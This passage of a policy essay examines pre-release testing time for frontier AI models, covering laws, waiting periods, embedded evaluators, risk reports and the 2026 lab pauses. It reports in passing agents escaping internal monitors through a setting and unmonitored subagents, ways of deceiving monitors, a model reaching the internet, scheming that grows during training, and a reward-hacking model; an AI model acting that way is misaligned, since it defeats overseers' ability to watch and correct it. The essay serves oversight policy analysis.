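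But such groups tend to grow. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announces an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. If, in a given year, each of 3,000 users has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or losing control of their account, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. Monitored use by trusted defenders can still show how the model behaves on long tasks, but it can't replace tests of what the model could do for an attacker or of the safeguards meant to stop one.

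**Published weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or take the model back. In the formula, t has no upper limit. Premise 5 is true here for any model capable of serious harm, because the developer has to find out everything it wants to know about the risk before publication.

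The developer could, however, first offer the model through its own servers for some months, with monitoring, and then publish the weights. This would add long runs from actual use to the assessment before publication, which can't be reversed. Testers would still have to examine versions without safeguards, because ordinary customers on the developer's servers wouldn't have access to those versions.

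The delay might hurt developers of open models commercially, since their models compete partly by staying close to the frontier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI described the hacking abilities of some models with published weights as only a few months behind the frontier.

A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. METR points out that this makes training much less reversible than release. A company can stop serving a model to customers, but the risk of theft remains for as long as it keeps the weights. To be able to withdraw a model, the company therefore needs security in place before it finishes training.

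## Rules, waiting periods and resident evaluators

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary. OpenAI chose to review its models during development and Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, but either company could choose differently next time. Laws, fixed waiting periods and outside evaluators based inside a company could make such practices harder to drop. But each takes effect before a particular event, such as a training run, the first use by staff or the public release. A measure that gives testers an extra month before release may give them no extra time before staff start using the model.

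### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. According to AI Futures Notes, the Act assumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Act doesn't specify how long the evaluation should last.

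The Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this in some other way. The Code's figure of 20 business days is only an example, so a signatory that gave testers ten days could still argue that ten were enough.

The Code is firmer about who does the testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point to its Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. (There are exceptions, for example when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.)

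Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, released Astra a month later, after giving SecureBio four business days to assess it. The Commission could decide that this was too short, or accept it because OpenAI's own staff had longer. Laboratories would learn more from either decision about the minimum time they must allow than from the wording of the Code.

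California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before releasing such a model to the public, the developer must publish a report on its risk assessments, its evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

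*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and has the same reporting requirements as SB 53, according to AI Futures Notes.

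Charnock and colleagues cite a section of Illinois' SB 315 that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Another section requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI each release a leading model about every 66 days, so one audit would cover five or six releases, most of them long past. The audit could still affect how much time testers get. An auditor could report that outside testers got four days when the company's framework promised four weeks, but would have nothing to report if the framework promised no particular time. Expecting an audit therefore gives a company reason to keep its promises about testing time, but also to make fewer of them.

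| Law | When it applies | Minimum testing time | Outside evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Before sale in the EU | None, but the Code suggests 20 business days | Required for signatories, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Before public release, plus regular summaries on internal use | None | The developer discloses their involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Before public release | None | The developer discloses their involvement |
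| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit | None | An auditor checks compliance with the law |

None of these laws guarantees testers any extra time. Requiring companies to publish how long each outside tester had the model could still have some effect. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. The dates of outside access would be a small addition to those frameworks.

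### Government holds on two models

The US government delayed two releases in mid-2026. AI Futures Notes writes that the government placed export controls on Claude Fable to delay its deployment and restricted GPT-5.6 from public release. The post doesn't date either measure or name the legal authority for the restriction on GPT-5.6.

Export controls limit the supply of technology to foreign countries and citizens. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the country can count as an export. This may be why AI Futures Notes suggests that the control on Fable could have delayed Anthropic's own use of the model as well as its release. Development continued in the meantime.

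The restriction may explain the 13 days between the limited and general releases of the Sol version of GPT-5.6. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after the limited release, so the delay may have given at least one outside tester more time.

Holds like these are a poor substitute for a planned evaluation window. Testers can't schedule three weeks of work around a restriction that might end tomorrow, and a government can lift it for reasons unrelated to test results. The holds were also exceptions to federal policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

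Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and again before release. Regulators would have the authority to block any of these three steps if the risk was unacceptable. A tester who needed two more weeks could then appeal to regulators as well as the company.

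### Making the company's own staff wait

A waiting period can also apply to a lab's own use of a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would try one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company won't use any model that advances the frontier in research on upcoming models for 14 days after training it. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.

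Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) adds that the two-week wait gives human researchers time to study the new model. If Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, it can still do safety and security work during that time.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists speed limits on self-improvement as one of five principles for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own, which the company may lengthen over time. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period under the proposal, and that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

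The table shows how many complete test rounds on a three-month task fit into Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90. It assumes that all runs in a round happen at the same time and adds five days per round for reading results and making repairs.

| Wait | Rounds if the system works at five times human speed | Rounds at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 1 | 0 |
| 60 days | 6 | 2 |
| 90 days | 9 | 3 |

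In 14 days, testers could watch a fast system do the whole task once and make repairs. They would barely have time for a second full-length run to check the repairs, with less than a day left to review the results. For a system that works at human speed, only the longer waiting periods allow time for one round.

A waiting period gives a laboratory time to test a model, but the laboratory could let the period pass without testing. To prevent this, a rule would have to require a finished assessment as well as a minimum wait.

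The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. Anthropic's 14 days start when training ends, but the company decides when that is, and a checkpoint from the week before may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A stricter rule could cover checkpoints too, but every repair produces a new version of the model. Restarting the wait after each repair would give staff a reason to put off small repairs, but without restarts a laboratory could start the wait with an early version and then change it substantially. Someone would have to judge which changes are small enough not to restart the wait.

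Enforcement is also difficult, because an auditor would need to see the company's computers or their records to find out which models staff are using for research.

Amodei's longer wait could also change the pace of development. With 66 days between Anthropic's leading models, a model would become available for research at about the time its successor came out, so researchers would be working with help from a model about one generation old. But the proposed wait covers only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might avoid it by splitting a large improvement into several small ones. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about half from one leading model to the next, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as "much more capable".

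### The objection to delaying only public release

AI Futures Notes' argument about Mythos Preview applies to any waiting period that delays only public release. During that period, a model with bad aims could already be passing those aims on to its successor inside the company.

The post gives several reasons to doubt that people would stop that successor's release at the last moment. The model might appear safe when it isn't, or outmaneuver the people deciding whether to release it. Competition and the model's usefulness would pressure the company to release it. Even if the company refused, the model might escape, or someone might steal its weights and release it.

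Keeping models from the public also has drawbacks. Fewer people can use the strongest systems, and safety researchers have to study weaker ones. A long delay may end in one large jump in the capabilities available to the public. The post argues that society would adapt more easily to a series of smaller steps.

Comparing the newest model that staff can use with the newest one on sale gives a rough measure of the gap. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the public gets each model 90 days after staff do, the staff's model has about 1.8 times the time horizon of the public's. A wait that applies equally to staff and the public doesn't create a gap, so the objection applies only to the extent that the public waits longer.

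The US holds fit that description, although the one on Fable may have delayed internal use too. AI Futures Notes also raises concerns about the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they impose requirements before public release. This concern seems less serious, since none of these laws sets a minimum testing time, and a company can prepare most of its documents while it tests.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models, which could widen the gap. But Reuters reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which tends to narrow it.

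The objection mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the wait postpones the internal research that is the main concern in AI Futures Notes. In a footnote, the post argues that companies should release models publicly before using them for internal AI research, at least when the models can do most or all of that research themselves. Anthropic could follow that order under its own rule by releasing a model within the two weeks, but testers would then have less than two weeks with the finished model before release.

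A 60-day ban on research use would let a laboratory avoid that problem. It could give outside testers 20 business days (four weeks) before releasing the model, then keep it out of AI research for another month. The public would then have the model before it was used to build a successor.

The post acknowledges that rival companies can use a public model to speed up their own research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Internal use can also help a company find out how a model behaves, as it did for OpenAI with its long-running model. The post accepts this but still favors having companies try a model in less sensitive work before letting it do AI research.

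### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments let outside evaluators examine systems that ordinary testers can't access. Charnock and colleagues describe the first one, carried out in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents.

METR found several faults that Anthropic hadn't known about. An agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting, because the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool. Because of another bug, they didn't cover "subagents", the helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work. METR also found what it called "extremely effective and robust" ways of deceiving the monitors.

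These findings affect premise 5, since a laboratory can replace part of its testing with monitoring only if the monitoring works. The subagent bug is especially relevant to months-long projects because a system is likely to divide such work among subagents. A tester with only external access to the model would probably not have been able to find the bug. But METR's account of the exercise doesn't mention checking whether staff respond properly to alerts, so that response may not have been tested.

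The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was the second embedded assessment. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which agreed to further visits that brought the total to six. Even then, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so access "like an employee's" can vary considerably in practice.

Charnock and colleagues compare three ways of setting the length of an assessment. A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, which helps both sides plan. However, nobody knows how long the work will take until the evaluators understand the systems, and evaluators who find something unexpected near the end may not have time to investigate it. A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have answered their questions to an agreed standard, perhaps with a maximum length. This gives them time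 to repeat tests that went wrong, but the company may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

Both kinds leave gaps between visits. If evaluators spend three weeks at a company every quarter, and a release is equally likely to fall on any day, there is a 77% chance that they won't be there when it happens. A predictable schedule also lets the company tidy up before each visit. A company that arranges visits case by case may invite evaluators mainly when it expects favorable findings.

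In the third arrangement, evaluators stay at the company permanently. They learn the company's systems and don't have to set everything up again for each assessment. They can also check whether repairs still work after the systems change. Charnock and colleagues think the speed of AI progress already justifies this, despite the extra staff and the risk that evaluators become too close to the people they assess. To reduce that risk, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company regularly review the findings.

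Permanent inspectors are common in other industries. The US nuclear regulator places at least two at every nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors have a continuous presence at the largest banks. Slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is there. Under a rule like the one for slaughterhouses, an AI company would have to keep its evaluators satisfied to stay in business. Charnock and colleagues ask for less. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and to take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. Particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government agency.

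Resident evaluators need little extra time at the end of development if they can start during training. Starting early also lets them catch warning signs that later disappear. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of another goal, increased during training but could no longer be detected in the finished model. OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later, a change that evaluators would miss if they saw only the last checkpoint.

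They also cite a model that Anthropic called "Hacker-Opus", which sought rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's automated tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. More time with the same tests probably wouldn't have helped, but evaluators who could examine the training might have known to try something else.

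Charnock and colleagues exclude the final tests before release from their paper because testers usually need only an outside connection to the model for those. A permanent team could still do these tests faster because it would already have everything running, while an outside tester with four days might spend one of them on set-up. But a permanent team could not shorten a single run on a three-month task.

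Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic writes that evaluators should be independent, meaning that they don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

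Accenture has a conflict of interest. It formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, so it can earn money from the success of the models it evaluates. A firm of Accenture's size probably doesn't depend on that income, so it may meet Anthropic's criterion. But a finding that delayed a release could leave its consultants with less work. Readers will have less reason to trust a favorable report from Accenture than the same report from an evaluator with no such partnership.

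### Risk reports on their own schedule

A safety assessment can cover several models and continue past any one release. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on periodic Risk Reports that cover the company's models and safeguards at a given time. Work on a report can take as long as necessary without delaying a launch or being cut short by one.

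The same version weakened Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Companies at the frontier often release similar models within days of each other, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. It can still delay a model because of a bad Risk Report, but outsiders now have a weaker commitment to hold it to.

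The August 2026 report assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Outside reviews of two of its sections followed on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after that date. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 four days after the second review. Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so the frontier time horizon had about doubled between 15 July and the second review.

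The two reviews differed greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR's team has since received access it did not have for the review, and METR expects different terms in future.

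The second review was part of METR's larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. That is longer than the average interval between releases of Anthropic's leading models, so METR could hardly have done the study between one release and the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

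In November, months after the date the August report covered, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An early warning is much less useful if outsiders confirm it only after the company has built the next models.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which covered a single release, estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's longer study put the figure at about two times because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A review tied to public releases would have left those models out, although they were the most relevant to what the company could build next.

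Outsiders still had to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means readers have to rely on an evaluator's reputation because they can't see the evidence.

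Periodic reports allow more time for the work than assessments before release, which leave testers too little, but they may not cover the newest model. A company could combine the two by relying on its latest report for a model close to those it covered and requiring a separate assessment for anything much stronger. It would have to set the threshold for a separate assessment carefully, because even if reports came out every three months without delay, a new model could have nearly 1.8 times the time horizon of those in the latest report.

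## Slowing the releases: pauses by one laboratory and agreements among several

If an evaluator inside a laboratory concludes that a model needs another month of testing, the company has to release it a month later, perhaps just as a rival launches something similar. Many people in the industry think a laboratory that delays alone would lose too much ground to its competitors.

### Why each laboratory would rather the other waited

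Suppose laboratories A and B have each finished a model of about the same quality, and each can test it for two weeks or for eight. (The numbers are invented.) If both release after two weeks, each earns $100 million. If both wait, each earns $90 million, because the model is on sale for less time. If only one waits, it loses customers to its rival and earns $60 million, while the rival earns $130 million.

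A serious accident costs the laboratory responsible $1 billion. The chance of one is 3% after two weeks of testing and 0.5% after eight, so the expected accident cost is $30 million or $5 million. Subtracting it gives these profits:

| | B tests for two weeks | B tests for eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests for two weeks | A $70m, B $70m | A $100m, B $55m |
| A tests for eight weeks | A $55m, B $100m | A $85m, B $85m |

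Both laboratories would be better off if both waited. But each earns $15 million more by testing for two weeks, whatever the other does, so neither waits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to countries as well as companies.

Waiting alone costs A $40 million in sales and saves it only $25 million in expected accident costs. It becomes rational when

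(p₂ − p₈) × D × s > L

Here p₂ and p₈ are the chances of an accident after two and eight weeks of testing, D is the total damage an accident causes, s is the share of that damage the laboratory pays for, and L is the profit it loses by waiting.

In the example, waiting alone becomes worthwhile for the laboratory once an accident would cost it more than $1.6 billion. Liability can have the same effect by raising s. If the accident does $5 billion of damage, the laboratory in the example pays for a fifth of it. If courts made it pay a third, waiting alone would save it about $42 million, slightly more than waiting costs.

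Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants new safety laws to leave existing liability in place. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives don't align. One problem is that a company can't pay for more damage than its assets cover, so the share it pays falls as accidents get larger.

A large lead reduces L. If A's model is so much better that customers will wait for it, A loses only the $10 million from six weeks off the market. A good reputation might reduce L too. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

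Laboratories also face this choice repeatedly, about every 66 days for OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose A tests each release for eight weeks until B cuts its testing short, then tests for only two weeks from then on. By cheating, B would gain $15 million on one release but lose $15 million on each later one, leaving it worse off overall after two more releases. Both could therefore keep testing for eight weeks without a contract, provided each can see how long the other tested. At present they mostly can't, because companies rarely publish their testing dates.

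### The pauses of 2026

If competition made waiting impossible, nobody would have waited in 2026, but several laboratories did.

| Laboratory and what it held back | Length | Main reason given | Effect on assessment before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and early results from Astra | Mostly repaired containment and monitoring |
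| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Too little evidence of alignment | More assessment, but before training |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days after 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Repaired containment |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported 28 September | Poor conduct in internal tests | The assessment stopped the release |
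| Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, reported 31 August | Security and alignment | Repaired containment and interrupted some tests |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment | No finished model to test yet |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No end date, announced 30 November | Better detection of misuse | Could give testers more time |
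| Meta: a Muse model | Not published | Safety and security | Unknown |

OpenAI's two-week pause in training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company didn't publish the exact dates, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said by 30 July that the Hugging Face incident forced it to pause training, so the pause may have begun in July.

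During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring and attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses. Immediately after the incident, it had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, and then decided case by case which work could resume. The company writes that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

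A rule written in advance also played a part. Fortune describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a commitment to pause once a model reached the critical level. The wording OpenAI adopted in 2025 is a little weaker. It requires sufficient safeguards during development, so a company that already had them could continue. OpenAI didn't have them when Astra's first results came in. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

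OpenAI kept the largest run on hold for longer because it wanted to learn first how models behaved in smaller training runs. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. The delay gave more time for assessment, although OpenAI was deciding whether to train a model, and the release was still some way off.

A pause can even leave testers with less time. IT之家 reports that the September halt covered evaluation as well as training, so for 11 days (until about 1 October) OpenAI couldn't test its strongest models in the normal way. The Astra work that OpenAI suspended in August also included evaluation, though OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic similarly halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments that summer.

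Outside testers gained very little from these slowdowns. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of plans to delay the release. SecureBio, an outside biology team, still got only four business days with the model. OpenAI stopped large parts of its own research for weeks that same summer, so I doubt that competition alone explains the short testing windows. Habit and scheduling probably matter too, and they are much easier to change.

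OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an assessment changing a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but withdrew it because of how it behaved in internal tests. The next leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. OpenAI reduced the effect of the delay by releasing other models in the meantime, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, while the training halt was still in force. It hasn't said how much of the delay it spent training the replacement and how much it spent testing it.

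Anthropic's delay is the longest with a stated length, and Amodei presents it as a choice made in advance. According to The Straits Times, he said the company had pushed back its next model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Diario TI, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

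Six weeks is close to the 45 days that three careful rounds of testing took in the earlier schedule with 14-day runs. But Anthropic is waiting before pretraining, the first stage of training, so there is no new model to test yet. It can use the extra time to build better tests, environments and monitors, which would shorten the work later.

Anthropic's pause on general releases could help testers more directly, but it may not have delayed anything yet. The company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. At its average interval of 66 days between releases, its next leading model would come out around 14 January 2027, so only a release well after that date would show that the company had delayed it.

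### Whether rivals used the time

Outsiders can see a rival's releases during another laboratory's pause, but not how much training it does. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, after an 84-day gap between releases, its longest since August 2025. Anthropic doesn't seem to have hurried to exploit OpenAI's summer pause, and it was holding back some of its own work for part of that time.

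OpenAI's pause also had little visible effect on its release schedule. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the company's average interval of 67 days. The interval might have been shorter without the pause, but OpenAI remained among the leading labs after suspending one kind of training for two weeks.

Google looks like a better example of a rival that kept going. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who contrasted Google's progress with Amodei's appeal to the government. But Google released all four of its autumn Gemini 4 models before Anthropic announced its delay, and must have started work on them much earlier. The releases show that Google wasn't slowing down, but not that it took advantage of Anthropic's decision.

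The main test of the six-week delay will come in 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by about 30% in that time. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic keeps its customers despite the delay, other companies will have less reason to fear that waiting six weeks would lose them theirs.

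The pauses so far fit the incentive argument better than the word "impossible" suggests. Most of OpenAI's followed an escape or a dangerous test result, which raised its estimate of how damaging an accident would be. None of the laboratories announced longer assessments for every future model. Such assessments would be more useful than pauses for months-long tasks, because faults that emerge late in a task may not have appeared by the time a company decides the model is safe.

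### Three attempts at slowing together

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories include chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signatures and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

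The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says they want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't ask for a stop or a pause.

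The letter does not bind its signatories and sets no testing period. There is also nothing yet to check, because methods of checking are among the things the signatories want governments to develop. They do acknowledge "intense competitive pressure" on each company. Because people who would have to wait have said publicly that they would like everyone to wait, governments have less reason to fear that the whole industry would resist a common rule.

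In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access close to that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

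Amodei's plan relies on evaluators for checking. In principle, they could give each of the two laboratories in the example a trustworthy account of how long the other tested. Without that, each would have to rely on the other's word. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI gives a reason for caution about relying on a laboratory's word. Judging from recent incidents, he says in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the evaluations that laboratories publish may not represent how their models are actually used. But according to thezvi, companies are already giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

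Amodei wants companies to take "adequate time" over alignment and safeguards but doesn't say how long that is. According to Diario TI, his November sequel proposes letting regulators block the training or release of models whose abilities pass certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no values for the thresholds. The only period he suggests, 60 to 90 days, is a wait before using a model to build its successors, so a company could comply and still give outside testers just four days before release.

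thezvi also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. The large laboratories already test their models before release, he writes, so a law that merely required testing would change little. In the terms of this argument, a rule needs a minimum length, a required result, or someone with the power to say that the work isn't finished.

Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, but suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would give testers more time, but staff would have the stronger models throughout, which is the gap that AI Futures Notes warned about.

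The third attempt is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

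An auditor is a more definite check than anything in the letter, and the signatories include companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. But none of the three measures specifies how long testing must last. As with Illinois' yearly audits, an auditor could hold a company only to the testing time the company had promised.

### The case against slowing

Some people think the danger doesn't justify slowing releases. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't see the cause for concern. Anthropic's evidence in June was largely that AI writes more of its code, which he thinks shows that the technology is helpful. He objects to the forecast of runaway self-improvement. The case for watching a model complete a long task before selling it doesn't depend on that forecast,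 because the failures at OpenAI had already happened.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. He mentioned that Meta had itself delayed a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. Companies did hold models back in 2026 without an agreement, which partly supports him. But each company decided for itself what counted as a good enough reason, and an agreement is meant to restrain the one that sees the least danger, since it will usually release first.

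Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Policymakers and laboratories also fear that if the US slowed alone, China would take the lead in AI. Axios adds that Chinese models with published weights are closing the gap with American ones.

Giving outside testers the full 20 business days would push releases back once, by about three weeks. Competition with China is a weak objection to a delay of that size unless the US lead is very short. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Three weeks is 6% to 12% of a lead that long, and a larger share of a shorter one.

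This objection is much stronger against the delay Amodei hopes for. He writes that slowing down might add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. That is longer than the lead he describes, so US companies could gain that much time only if China slowed too or fell further behind. He therefore combines the slowdown with restrictions on exporting chips to China and stronger protection against theft. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the problem is manageable.

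The restrictions make Chinese cooperation harder to get. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each side needs a way to learn about the other's accidents before it can trust the other to act on them, though a hotline doesn't itself slow releases.

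Under competition law, rivals that agree to hold back their products normally risk prosecution, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse choices. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A common testing standard written by an independent body is probably safer legally than a private agreement on release dates. A law imposing the same minimum requirements on every company would avoid the problem, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's worry that legislation takes time while AI advances quickly. He wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel.

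Others distrust the people proposing to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a pace that keeps it there. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

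Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears almost the opposite. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules made for companies with large legal teams to let incumbents shut out newcomers. A published minimum testing time would leave less room for both kinds of abuse than a regulator's general power to decide when a model is ready, because anyone could check whether the minimum had been applied equally.

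Delay also postpones the models' benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year could mean that a great many people die before the cures arrive. Three more weeks of testing would do far less harm, especially as researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. An accident that led to a long compulsory halt could delay the cures by more than the testing would.

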